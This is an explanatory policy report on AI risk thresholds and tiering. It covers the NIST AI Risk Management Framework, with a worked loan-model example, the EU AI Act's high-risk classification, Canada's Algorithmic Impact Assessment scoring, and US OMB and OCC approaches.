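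Newer grades cover whole frameworks, so they don't show whether the tolerances have improved. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), a panel of experts gave Anthropic's framework a B-, OpenAI's a C+, Google DeepMind's a C, Meta's a C- and xAI's a D. On 24 February, a new version had replaced the Anthropic policy that Stelling and colleagues scored, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The index still advised Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to make theirs measurable.

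Some companies judge their risk against their competitors' models, a practice that GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* says needs closer scrutiny. They argue that holding back a model prevents little harm if a rival's equally dangerous model is already available. But suppose the yearly chance of some catastrophe is 1%, and each company may add up to 0.5 percentage points to the risk from models already on the market. Ten releases that each add 0.4 points would raise the chance to 5% without any company breaking the rule. A fixed baseline, such as the risk without any AI, would prevent this gradual increase. It could also put a careful company at a disadvantage if its rivals ignored the limit, which is a reason for a regulator to set one limit for all companies.

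### Can a limit work when the estimates are so uncertain?

SaferAI's estimate for one kind of ransom attack, aided by the AI of late 2025, ranged from $8.8 million to $1.75 billion a year. If the limit were $500 million, nobody could tell from this estimate whether the risk exceeded it. Developers would also have a reason to choose assumptions that gave a low figure.

A regulator can build the uncertainty into the limit. For example, a rule might require 95% confidence that the yearly harm will stay below $2 billion. SaferAI's estimate would meet that limit but not one of $1 billion. A developer with poor evidence has a wider range of estimates and is more likely to fail, so it has a reason to collect better evidence. However, the rule will also hold back some harmless models. Koessler and colleagues think the margin of safety should be larger where harm is grave and irreversible. To discourage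 estimates that understate the risk, they suggest that regulators check the figures or require outside assessors, with a different assessor for each step of a scenario so that nobody can manipulate the overall estimate.

This reply is convincing for harms that are common enough to count. A hospital can find out within a few months whether the sepsis alert misses more than 5% of cases. The reply is much weaker for a limit such as a 1 in 10 million chance per year of an AI-assisted attack that kills 100 people, because any estimate of that chance would rest almost entirely on expert judgment. For such risks, a numerical limit can help set priorities and triggers, but it cannot yet show that a model is safe enough.

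### Do rights violations belong in the calculation?

Suppose the hospital's appointment scheduler shortens the average wait from 20 days to 15, but wheelchair users, who are 2% of patients, now wait 30 days. The total benefit easily exceeds the harm, but many people would still call this discrimination and say that no amount of time saved for other patients could justify it. Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that risk limits rest mostly on the principle of utility, which counts overall welfare rather than individual liberties. If the unit of harm is deaths, the wheelchair users' longer wait does not count.

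Defenders of limits can answer that a limit need not add together everyone's gains and losses. The hospital could require that no group's average wait rises, however much other patients gain. US rules for liquefied natural gas plants already set stricter risk limits for places such as schools, hospitals and prisons. A legislature can also ban a practice outright, such as ranking patients by ethnicity, and set a numerical limit only on the chance that a permitted system will do it by accident. It would be hard to set that limit at zero, because human schedulers sometimes discriminate too, and a zero-risk rule would exclude them as well.

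The reply leaves an important part of the objection unanswered. Probabilities can help enforce a right, but they cannot determine which practices violate one, or how many late appointments are as bad as one act of discrimination. Lawmakers have to decide both before anyone calculates a risk.

### What if the people at risk never agreed to it?

A company that releases a powerful model collects the revenue, while the victims of an attack made with it may never have used the model or heard of the company. Some risks, such as those of experimental surgery, are usually considered acceptable if the person exposed to them has agreed. The victims of an AI attack have no say in a limit that the company sets for itself.

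Asking everyone for consent is impossible, though, when a risk falls on the whole public. If each person had a veto, nobody could build a power station or a road. Safety law replaces individual consent with a decision by an accountable public body, and it gives extra protection to people who did not choose the risk. This is why the British limit for the public is a tenth of the limit for workers, who are paid. Koessler and colleagues likewise argue that regulators should ideally set the limits for AI, because they have more legitimacy than companies and better incentives when the harm falls on people outside the company.

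This works best when the people at risk live under the regulator that sets the limit. The US nuclear safety goals apply to individual risk within one mile of a plant and societal risk within 50 miles, and nearly everyone in those areas lives under the government that licensed the plant. A model released in California can help someone attack a hospital in Kenya, whose patients have no vote in California and no regulator with power over the developer. A national limit can count their deaths equally, but they would have a say in how many deaths are acceptable only through an agreement between governments.

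## What does NIST's guidance say about measuring and tiering AI risk?

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 on 26 January 2023. Congress had ordered the work in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* overview says more than 240 organisations contributed over 18 months. The framework is voluntary and applies to any AI system in any sector.

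NIST's guidance defines risk as a composite of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences, which can be good or bad. It gives no formula for combining the two, so a risk matrix, an expected loss and a full risk curve would all fit the definition.

### One loan model, four functions

NIST divides the work of managing AI risk into four functions, called Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. *NIST AI RMF 1.0* (Saxton, 2026) counts 72 subcategories under them. Each describes an outcome, such as a documented risk tolerance, but none has a pass mark.

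Suppose a bank wants a model to screen loan applications. Under the Govern function, the board makes someone responsible for the model, finds out which lending laws apply, and decides how closely the bank should examine such systems.

Under Map, the staff write down what the model is for, whom it affects and how the bank makes the same decisions now. They list what could go wrong, including refusing people who would have repaid and lending to people who can't. They estimate the likelihood and size of each harm from past use, incident reports and outside feedback. They also record the bank's risk tolerance, which the board sets here at wrongly refusing no more than 7% of creditworthy applicants.

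Under Measure, the bank tests the model on the files of 1,000 men and 1,000 women who repaid earlier loans. Loan officers who don't know how the loans turned out judge the same files. The results are invented:

| | Men wrongly refused | Women wrongly refused | All wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan officers | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| Model | 3% | 8% | 5.5% |

If 10,000 creditworthy people apply each year, half of them women, the model would wrongly refuse 550 of them and the officers 700. But the model would wrongly refuse more women, 400 compared with the officers' 350.

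Under Manage, the bank decides whether to drop the model, retrain it, accept the risk or add a safeguard. The model meets the board's tolerance, which has no separate limits for men and women. If officers review every refusal and overturn half of the wrongful ones, 275 wrongful refusals remain, 200 of them for women. The bank documents that residual risk, keeps monitoring the model and prepares a way to switch it off.

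A bank that reduced wrongful refusals to 550 and one that reduced them further, to 275, could both say they had followed the framework. Lending law might forbid the gap between men and women in either case, but NIST sets no limit on it.

### What the Measure function asks for

Measure has 22 of the 72 subcategories, in four groups.

| Group | What NIST asks for | What the bank might do |
|---|---|---|
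| Methods | Choose metrics for the most significant risks first, record what nobody can measure, and involve people who did not build the system | Start with wrongful refusals and have another team check the test |
| Evaluation | Test in conditions like those of real use, covering reliability, safety, security, transparency, explainability, privacy, fairness and environmental impact | Use recent applications and compare groups of applicants |
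| Tracking | Follow known and new risks over time, and let affected people report problems and appeal | Watch the refusal rate each month and hear appeals |
| Feedback | Ask users and experts in the field whether the measurements make sense | Ask loan officers whether the test files resemble their usual work |

NIST's subcategory on safety comes closest to setting a threshold. An organisation is expected to demonstrate that a system's residual risk does not exceed the organisation's risk tolerance, which the organisation sets itself.

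NIST allows measurements to be qualitative or quantitative, so an assessor who rates fairness as "good" has measured it. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework Concept Paper* (2021), an early outline, placed assessing the likelihood and consequences of events under Measure, but the final version puts it under Map. An organisation may therefore record its first estimate of likelihood before it has tested anything, and the wording does not require that estimate to be a number.

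### Why measurement is hard

NIST acknowledges that some AI risks are too poorly understood to measure, and warns that this doesn't make a system either high-risk or low-risk. ITI (2022), a trade association of technology companies, had asked for part of this warning in its comments on the first draft because it worried that people would treat missing data as a reason to halt a technology. NIST's wording is more even-handed, because NIST also warns against treating missing data as a reason for confidence.

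The bank's test has several of the problems NIST lists. Evaluating an AI system that would replace human decisions requires a human baseline, which is hard to establish because people and AI systems do a task differently. Every file in the bank's test belonged to someone the bank had already approved. The test therefore leaves out good applicants whom officers turned away, and probably makes the officers' decisions look better than they were. Metrics can also be too simple or ignore differences between groups, as the 5.5% average does.

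If the bank buys the model, the vendor may use different metrics than the bank does or refuse to disclose them. Laboratory results may not match those in real use, and risks can change over a system's life. A model that the bank tested during an economic boom could make very different mistakes in a recession. If nobody can explain how the model reaches its decisions, it is harder to predict which applicants it will treat badly.

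### Tolerance and priorities without tiers

NIST does not set risk tolerances. It says an organisation should look first to existing laws, regulators' guidelines and professional standards, and should define a "reasonable" tolerance itself where there are none. NIST concedes that until people agree on how to specify tolerances, a risk management framework may not be readily applicable in some settings.

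NIST's guidance describes one condition for halting work on an AI system. If the system presents unacceptable risk, for instance because severe harm is already occurring or "catastrophic risks are present", the organisation should stop development and deployment safely until it can manage the risk. NIST sets no measurable threshold for this condition and does not require anyone outside the organisation to agree that a system has met it.

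The framework also suggests that systems may deserve higher initial priority if they use sensitive personal data or if their outputs affect people directly or indirectly. Systems that interact only with other machines and learn from non-sensitive data, such as measurements of the physical environment, may deserve lower initial priority. ITI had asked for a similar distinction and gave weather data analysis as an example of a system that doesn't face people. The loan model belongs in the first group. But NIST doesn't set different duties for the two groups, and it warns that a system that doesn't interact directly with people can still have downstream effects on their safety.

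The framework therefore contains no risk tiers for AI systems. An organisation can create its own, and so can a regulator.

### The tiers NIST planned and dropped

NIST once planned to include tiers in its AI Risk Management Framework. Its December 2021 concept paper proposed three components: a core made up of the functions, profiles that adapt the core to particular needs, and "Implementation Tiers". NIST borrowed this structure from its Cybersecurity Framework, where the tiers run from "partial" to "adaptive" and describe how thoroughly an organisation manages its risks.

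The AI tiers would likewise have graded organisations. They were meant to help people judge whether an organisation had sufficient processes and resources, including engineering tools and engineers with AI expertise, to manage its risks. An organisation's tier would not have shown how risky a particular system was, so a bank with an excellent risk department could have been in the top tier while running a dangerous loan model.

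NIST left the tiers out of its first full draft in March 2022. An accompanying note gave no reason but said NIST might add them later if stakeholders found them helpful. In *Response to NIST AI RMF Initial Draft*, Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022) replied that the tiers would not have great value for many users, and that leaving them out might prevent confusion with the risk tiers in the EU's AI Act, which, unlike NIST's, sort AI systems. NIST never restored the tiers, and this reply is the clearest explanation in the record of why it might not have wanted to.

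Others had wanted a different kind of tier. In its comments on the concept paper, ACM USTPC, the US technology policy committee of the Association for Computing Machinery, said NIST should identify "a tier of system integrity levels". ITI asked for criteria, with examples, to help companies work out the risk level of a particular use, but it did not want NIST to classify specific uses as "high-risk".

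Barrett and colleagues also objected that the first draft left out the concept paper's passage on rare but very harmful events. That passage had advised organisations to consider the combined risk from many such events, which they could easily neglect if they assessed each one alone. They also pointed out that an existing NIST guide to cybersecurity risk assessment had an impact scale with a "catastrophic" level. NIST could have adapted that scale for AI, but the final framework has no severity scale. It does mention catastrophic risks in the passage about when to stop.

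### Profiles for generative AI and critical infrastructure

NIST kept profiles, which apply the framework's functions to a particular technology, sector or use. They are therefore the natural place for the detail that the general framework lacks.

NIST released the Generative AI Profile on 26 July 2024. It covers 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, from invented facts to help with making weapons, and suggests about 200 actions. It suggests that organisations defining risk tiers for generative AI consider factors such as possible malicious use, harm to public safety or fundamental rights, and psychological effects on users. It also suggests setting minimum performance levels for approving a system before deployment. NIST expects organisations to define the tiers and thresholds themselves.

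A profile for critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems, is at a much earlier stage. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) set out the plan on 7 April. The profile is meant to help operators tell suppliers what they require from an AI system, and to cover demands that are unusually strict in this field, including predictable behaviour, safe failure and gradual rather than sudden loss of function. Examples include a robot or vehicle with redundant safety systems and a fail-safe controller, and a system for predicting network stability that has verifiable performance guarantees.

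Engineers can test these properties, so the finished profile could contain levels that a regulator might later adopt. The concept note has none, but it invites operators and others to contribute examples, problems and existing standards through a community of interest.

NIST is also writing a Cyber AI Profile, which is a profile of its Cybersecurity Framework, not its AI framework. It covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence and protecting organisations from attacks that use AI (NIST, 2026).

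### A revision still in progress

In its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) from the framework. NIST still listed the revised version as upcoming in March 2026 and had not released it by early December 2026, more than 16 months after the order. Version 1.0 remains current, and NIST's *Executive Summary* carries a notice that a revision is in progress.

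NIST will presumably remove the wording in the Govern category on prioritising workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility when managing AI risk. It is harder to predict what will happen to the subcategory on environmental impact, which covers more than the climate, or to fairness, which NIST lists among the characteristics of trustworthy AI. The order didn't mention either.

Deleting these references would not release the bank from testing its loan model for bias. *NIST AI RMF 1.1* (2026), a blog post about the revision, notes that its readers still have duties under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the Fair Housing Act and similar state laws. The order also does not call for adding risk tiers or numerical tolerances, so the revision may leave the framework's main gap for regulators unfilled.

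### Putting AI risks on the same scale as other risks

On 22 October 2026 NIST released draft SP 800-221r1, a guide to managing technology risks across a whole organisation, for public comment until 7 December. Witte (2026), in *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk*, explains how to feed registers of such risks into an overall profile of the risks an organisation faces. It covers AI along with cybersecurity, privacy and supply chains. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) says organisations should be able to express these risks in financial, mission and reputational terms comparable to those used for other business risks.

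This is more quantitative than the AI framework. Suppose each wrongful refusal costs the bank $400 in lost profit, so the loan model's 550 wrongful refusals cost $220,000 a year. The bank also estimates a 2% chance each year of paying $20 million to settle a discrimination case, which adds an expected $400,000 and brings the total to $620,000. If a flood at its data centre has a 1% yearly chance and would cost $30 million, the expected loss is $300,000, and the executives can see that the loan model is the larger problem.

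But the $620,000 counts only the bank's loss. If each of the 550 applicants borrows elsewhere and pays $2,000 more, they lose $1.1 million in total, and none of it appears in the bank's calculation unless they sue or complain. A regulator that based tiers on such figures would be ranking AI systems by the danger they pose to their owners. To protect the public, it would also need figures for harm to outsiders, measured in a common unit.

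### Does using the framework reduce harm?

There is no published evidence that organisations using NIST's framework cause less harm than those that don't. In version 1.0, NIST said it would evaluate the framework's effectiveness in future work, and it encouraged users to check whether their own risk management had improved. But better risk management may not reduce harm, since a bank could hold more meetings and produce more documents about its loan model and still wrongly refuse as many applicants.

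Simply comparing organisations that use the framework with those that don't would be misleading, because adoption is voluntary and careful organisations are probably more likely to adopt it. A fairer test would introduce the framework to similar branches or companies at different times, in random order, and count the same harms in all of them. Researchers would also need to record what each organisation did, since two organisations can follow the framework very differently.

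NIST says that using the framework alone will not create the accountability, culture and incentives that effective risk management needs, and that these depend on commitment from senior leaders.

### Can a framework without levels trigger anything?

ACM USTPC doubted that a voluntary framework would be enough to create trust in AI. The framework's lack of levels is a separate weakness that making it compulsory would not fix. If a law required every lender to follow the framework, one lender could still tolerate 5% wrongful refusals and another 15%, and an official would have no numerical limit to cite against the second. The official also could not tell from the framework which lenders should hire an outside evaluator.

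The usual defence is that risk depends on context and NIST can't know every use in advance, so general risk levels could burden harmless systems and miss dangerous ones. The framework also had support from outside industry. CSER's *Response to NIST AI Risk Management Framework Concept Paper* endorsed the approach and urged NIST not to weaken it.

The defence is persuasive against a single list of dangerous AI systems, but it doesn't rule out risk levels for particular uses. For example, bank supervisors know the context of lending well. OCC (2026), a framework from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency for its bank examiners, includes illustrative risk tiers. It suggests classifying a system by the consequences of failure, how much authority the bank gives it and how closely people supervise it, rather than by its technical sophistication. A simple program that can start payments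 may therefore rank above an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

Those tiers are not a trigger either. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that they create no enforceable requirements for banks. They also suit generative AI and AI agents better than conventional credit models, which the OCC covers in separate guidance on model risk. But they show that a body that knows its sector can describe risk levels and still take context into account. NIST already sorts federal information systems into low, moderate and high security categories. Its draft on uplift trials could eventually help others measure one of the quantities that a trigger for AI might use.

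### Laws that refer to the framework

Some states have written the framework into law, mostly as a defence for companies that follow it. The online guide *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF)* lists safe harbours in Colorado, Texas and Virginia, but Virginia's governor vetoed that state's bill in March 2025. Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, offered a defence to a company that found and corrected a violation and otherwise complied with NIST's framework or a comparable standard. Texas protects a company that discovers a violation through internal review and substantially complies with the Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework.

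In these laws, the legislature decides which conduct or systems to regulate, and NIST's framework matters only once a duty exists. A court would then have to decide whether a company had complied with a framework that lets each company choose its own risk tolerance. A well-documented process would probably help the company more than a low rate of harm, because NIST describes the process in detail but never states an acceptable rate.

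Both states also refer to the latest version of NIST's text, so NIST can change what counts as a defence under state law by revising it, without a vote in the state legislature.

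## How do laws and regulators sort uses of AI into tiers?

The European Union, Canada and a US bank regulator have each described tiers for particular uses of AI, which NIST declined to do. The EU lists the uses that fall under each set of duties, Canada uses a scored questionnaire, and the US regulator relies on its examiners' judgement.

These approaches can classify the same software differently. Suppose a company sells a tool that reads job applications and ranks the applicants. Its customers are a bank in Germany, a department of the Canadian government and a bank in the United States.

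### The EU's lists

The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. It divides AI systems into four groups, mostly by what they are for.

| Group | Examples | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices (Article 5) | Social scoring, inferring employees' emotions | Nobody may sell or use such a system |
| High-risk systems (Article 6) | Safety components of the products listed in Annex I, and the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing | Risk management, data quality, documentation, human oversight and a conformity assessment, which is a check that the system meets the requirements |
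| Systems with transparency duties (Article 50) | Chatbots, image generators | Tell people that they are dealing with AI, or mark the output as artificial |
| Everything else | Spam filters | Almost none |

A single use of AI can fall into more than one group. For example, a chatbot that interviews job applicants is subject to both high-risk and transparency requirements. General-purpose models have separate rules.

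The company would classify its hiring tool in these steps:

1. **Is it an AI system?** A spreadsheet that sorts applicants by years of experience, using a rule that a person wrote, is not. This tool learned to rank people from past hiring decisions, so it is.
2. **Is it prohibited?** Ranking applications is legal. A version that inferred emotions from interview videos would not be, because the Act bans this in the workplace except for medical or safety reasons, and the European Commission counts recruitment as part of the workplace.
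3. **Is it covered by Annex I?** No. That annex lists laws on physical products such as lifts, toys and medical devices.
4. **Does Annex III list its purpose?** Yes. The annex includes systems intended to filter job applications or evaluate candidates.
5. **Does an exemption apply?** Article 6(3) exempts some systems whose purpose is on the list, but not this one.

The hiring tool is therefore high-risk. The company may carry out the conformity assessment itself, since biometric systems are the only Annex III uses that can require an outside body. The German bank has lighter duties, which include assigning competent people to oversee the tool and telling applicants that the bank is using it.

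The company estimates how often the tool rejects good applicants only after these steps, when its duties for high-risk systems require it to analyse the tool's risks.

### The exemption for minor tasks

Article 6(3) exempts an Annex III system that poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. The system must also do one of four things: perform a narrow procedural task, improve work that a person has finished, detect departures from earlier decision patterns without replacing human review, or prepare for an assessment. A system never qualifies if it profiles people, which means automatically using personal data to evaluate them, for example by predicting their performance at work.

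| What a version of the tool does | Exempt? |
|---|---|
| Finds duplicate applications | Probably, as a narrow procedural task |
| Improves the wording of a recruiter's draft job offer | Probably, as an improvement to finished work |
| Translates applications for recruiters | Probably, as preparation |
| Flags decisions that depart from a recruiter's usual pattern | Arguable, because it may be profiling the recruiter |
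| Ranks applicants | No, because it profiles them |

The company decides for itself whether a version is exempt. It must write down its reasons before selling the system, register the system in an EU database and show the reasons to the authorities if they ask. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act, simplified the registration. The company no longer has to enter a short summary of its reasons in the database, so a rejected applicant can see which exemption the company claimed but not why.

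Classification also depends on the maker's declared purpose. If a company's recruiter uses an ordinary chatbot to rank applicants, the company can become the legal provider of a high-risk system, with all the maker's duties. The chatbot's original maker must then help with documents and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system, as many makers presumably will in their terms.

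The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* on 19 May 2026, more than three months after the legal deadline of 2 February. The guidelines include practical examples and, according to Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, explain how to treat human involvement and AI agents. They are not binding, but Simon, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *AI Act Update*, expect them to influence how regulators classify systems. Secure Privacy reports that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026.

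### When the EU's duties begin

The high-risk duties for uses such as hiring were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them by 16 months and the high-risk duties for products by a year. Transparency duties began on schedule.

| Rules | Date of application |
|---|---|
| Original prohibitions | 2 February 2025 |
| Transparency duties | 2 August 2026 |
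| Marking of AI-generated content by systems already on sale before 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| New prohibitions on AI-generated sexual material | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses in Annex III, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk products in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

The European Parliament and Council attributed the postponement mainly to delays in preparing the technical standards that companies would use to comply and in setting up the national authorities that would supervise them.

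If the company lawfully sells one copy of its hiring tool before 2 December 2027, it can also keep selling the same design to private employers after that date without any high-risk duties, unless it changes the design significantly. This exemption gives companies a reason to launch early and then avoid improvements, or to describe a large change as a small one.

The Omnibus also changed which products count as high-risk. An AI component that only makes a product more convenient or efficient is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. For example, software that shortens the wait for a lift would normally not be high-risk, but software that stops the doors from closing on someone would be.

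The new prohibitions cover child sexual abuse material and realistic sexual images of identifiable people who have not consented. They apply to systems made to produce such material and to any system that could foreseeably and repeatedly produce it and lacks reasonable safeguards. One image generator can therefore be prohibited while another with the same capabilities is not, because the second has good filters. This is a rare case of an EU tier based on residual risk. The safeguards must prevent such output or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood, but lawmakers did not say what likelihood would be low enough.

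### Canada's questionnaire

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to federal departments, not private companies. Before a department uses an automated system to make or support an administrative decision about someone, it must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the result. The assessment in use in 2025 had 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation.

Risk questions cover the project, the algorithm, the decision, its effects and the data. Examples include whether the people affected are vulnerable, whether the algorithm is hard to explain and how easily the department could reverse a decision. The points from these answers add up to the raw impact score. Mitigation questions cover safeguards such as consulting experts, testing for bias and letting people appeal, and are scored separately.

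The department then calculates its final score:

- If it has at least 80% of the available mitigation points, it reduces the raw score by 15%.
- If it has less than 80%, the raw score stays the same.

The final score, as a percentage of the highest possible raw score, determines the impact level.

| Level | Score | Expected effects | Main duties that depend on the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0 to 25% | Little or none, brief and reversible | No outside review, and the system may decide alone |
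| II | 26 to 50% | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | Review by at least one kind of outside expert, but the system may still decide alone |
| III | 51 to 75% | High and hard to reverse | Expert review, a human final decision and approval by the head of the department |
| IV | 76 to 100% | Very high and irreversible | Review by at least two kinds of expert, a human final decision and approval by the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

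Suppose the Canadian department wants to use the hiring tool. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the highest possible raw score is 200 and that 50 mitigation points are available. The department's answers give a raw score of 110, which is 55% of the maximum and puts the tool in Level III.

With 39 mitigation points, or 78%, the department gets no reduction. A human must make every final decision. If it earns one more point, perhaps by documenting how it tested the data, it reaches 80% and the calculation becomes:

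final score = 110 × 0.85 = 93.5, and 93.5 ÷ 200 = 46.75%

One extra safeguard has moved the tool into Level II and so removed a more important safeguard, the requirement that a human make the decision to reject an applicant. Raising the mitigation score from 40 to 50 points would bring no further reduction, so the department has no reason under the formula to do more once it reaches 80%.

Mitigation can lower a system by at most one level, and only if its raw score is fairly close to the boundary. A system needs a raw score below about 59% to drop from Level III to Level II. A system that scores above about 88% stays in Level IV whatever safeguards the department adds.

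Like other weighted scores, the questionnaire can understate a single serious risk. An irreversible effect earns only some of the possible points, so a system whose decisions nobody can undo may still score in Level II if the other answers are mild. The department's staff also answer the questions about their own project. Publishing the answers helps because critics can challenge specific ones.

### Case-by-case judgement in the US

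US federal agencies classify their own AI systems using both a list and judgement. In April 2025 the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, which defines AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. The memorandum lists uses that agencies should presume to be high-impact, including screening applicants for federal jobs, but an agency's chief AI officer can overrule the presumption in writing. Agencies must test high-impact systems before deployment, assess their impact, monitor their performance, provide human oversight and offer a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to comply or stop using the system, although officials can grant waivers. Because there is only one special tier, the same minimum requirements apply to a system that screens job applicants and one that helps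 control a dam.

The OCC, which supervises national banks, relies more on judgement. Its framework of 4 November 2026 gives illustrative tiers based on the consequences of failure, human oversight and "transfer of agency", meaning how much the system can do without a person's approval.

Morrison Foerster lists further factors a bank could consider, including whether it can reverse a decision, how sensitive the data is, how many other systems depend on the AI system and what the AI system has permission to do. There is no formula for combining them.

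Suppose recruiters at the American bank read every application and use the hiring tool's ranking as a second opinion. A wrong ranking then has a limited effect, and an examiner might have little concern. If the bank instead lets the tool reject the bottom 80% of applicants, the same software affects people's careers far more. Under the EU's list, the tool is high-risk in both cases.

The OCC separates two forms of oversight. With a human in the loop, a person reviews and approves each output before the bank acts on it. With a human on the loop, a person monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. A recruiter who has an hour to approve 500 rejections is formally in the loop but can spend only about seven seconds on each, so an examiner could reasonably treat the rejections as automated.

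The OCC's non-binding framework is a resource for examiners, and the OCC does not expect banks to use it to assess themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Examiners should adapt their work to a bank's size and to how much each use matters. The OCC also tells them not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. A biased loan decision, for example, is a compliance risk whether a person or a program makes it. A high tier may therefore lead only to more questions from an examiner.

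On 17 April 2026, the OCC (2026), the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced their guidance on model risk, some of which dated from 2011. The new guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are novel and changing quickly. The framework, which came later, partly fills this gap. The guidance is not enforceable, and the regulators expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

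As a result, which document better fits the hiring tool depends on the technology inside it. This seems inconsistent with the OCC's view that technical sophistication should not determine a system's risk class. The three regulators planned to ask the public for information on banks' use of AI, which could lead to a common approach.

### Should a tier depend on how likely the harm is?

*News-Informed Probabilistic Models for AI Risk Analysis* (Fumagalli, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2026) repeats an old criticism of the EU's lists, that the criteria are fixed in advance and leave out how probable and how severe the harm would be in a particular setting. The rules can therefore be too strict for some systems and too lenient for others.

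Suppose a hiring tool wrongly rejects 1% of applicants. A small firm with 40 applicants a year would wrongly reject someone about once every two and a half years, while a recruitment platform with 4 million applicants would wrongly reject 40,000 people a year. Exposure differs by a factor of 100,000, but both uses are in the same tier. A text-based companion chatbot with millions of lonely users is on neither high-risk list, so its maker may have to do little more than tell users they are talking to a machine.

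The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. The Commission must consider both, along with the number of people affected, when it proposes to add a use to Annex III. Once a system is on the list, its maker must estimate the risks. Probability is missing mainly from the step in between, when a company works out whether its own system is high-risk.

There are good reasons to leave probability out of Annex III. A company can look up "recruitment" there before it has written any code, but can only guess the rate of wrongful rejections until it has a product to test. A competitor or a rejected applicant can also check the classification by reading the company's advertisement. If the tier depended on an estimated probability, the company would make the estimate and would gain from a low one, and the Canadian example shows that a single point can make a large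 difference.

A company can try to game a list by calling its ranking tool "application management software" and claiming that it only prepares files for recruiters. But an inspector can settle that dispute by watching what the tool does, which is much easier than auditing a probability estimate.

Fumagalli and colleagues suggest a way to account for context without relying on the company's own estimate. They use information from news reports of AI incidents to build a probabilistic model of how hazards, vulnerable groups and exposure are connected. One of their examples is a recruitment program that rejects candidates because errors in its training data interact with their ethnicity. Such a model could help officials identify which uses belong on a list. It is a poor basis for deciding one company's tier, because news reports, like incident databases, overrepresent visible failures.

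The case for lists is therefore strong for the uses they cover. A company needlessly placed in the high-risk group pays for extra paperwork, and the exemption for minor tasks removes some of these cases. The criticism is more serious for unlisted uses, because the Act never requires their makers to estimate the risk. The damage depends on how quickly lawmakers update the lists. The Commission proposed the Omnibus on 19 November 2025, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, and the new prohibitions in the final law took effect just over a year later. That is quick for legislation, but a popular app can reach millions of people in a year.

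### How often is the tier unclear?

The main advantage of a list is predictability, so it matters whether companies can tell which tier their systems fall into. Gowling WLG points out that a company that wrongly treats its system as high-risk spends money unnecessarily and may launch too late, while one that wrongly treats it as low-risk may face fines or lose access to the market.

The best-known count is now old. In 2023 appliedAI, a German organisation that helps companies adopt AI, published *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective*. Its researchers tried to classify 106 AI systems used in business under the drafts of the Act:

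| Result | Share of systems |
|---|---|
| High-risk | 18% |
| Not high-risk | 42% |
| Unclear | 40% |

Between 18% and 58% of the systems would have been high-risk, depending on how the unclear cases turned out. The Commission had expected 5 to 15% in its assessment of the proposed law. The systems were not a random sample, and specialists did the sorting, so the study doesn't show how often ordinary companies would be unsure, though they would probably have found the sorting harder.

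In another 2023 study, Hauer and colleagues classified systems from a German database and found that the draft Act would regulate only about 30% of them. But as in the other study, they often could not tell whether a provision applied. The two studies used different collections of systems, which is one reason neither figure is a reliable estimate for the whole market.

Both studies came before the final text, the exemption in Article 6(3) and the draft guidelines. The exemption could have made classification easier or harder, because it keeps some systems that do minor tasks out of the high-risk tier but adds terms that companies have to interpret, such as "narrow procedural task".

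More recently, in July 2026, the European Parliament and Council acknowledged that the Act's definition of a safety component was not clear enough for makers to tell whether their systems qualified, and rewrote it for that reason. They gave no percentage for how many were unsure. Repeating appliedAI's exercise with the new definition and the Commission's guidelines would show whether the share of unclear cases has fallen. Having several people classify each system separately would make the results more informative, since two confident assessors can still disagree.

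Canada's questionnaire produces a score from any set of answers, so it never returns "unclear". An official who doesn't know whether a decision's effects are "reversible" still has to choose an answer, and the final percentage doesn't show that the official was unsure. A form could let officials mark uncertain answers and then report the lowest and highest levels that those answers allow. If the hiring tool's range ran from Level II to Level III, the department would know that it had to settle those answers before letting the tool reject anyone on its own.

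## What marks out the general-purpose models that carry extra duties?

A general-purpose model has no single purpose that an official could look up on a list, as they could for a hiring tool. The model behind a hospital's appointment scheduler could also help a stranger look for flaws in the hospital's software. If regulators judged that model by its mildest use, they would impose no duties on it, but if they judged models by their worst conceivable use, they would put nearly all of them in the top tier.

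Risk tiers based on use also depend on someone declaring that use. An inspector can visit a bank that uses AI to rank job applicants, but a criminal who uses a chatbot to plan a break-in won't declare that use. Often only the developer can test the model before it reaches thousands of products.

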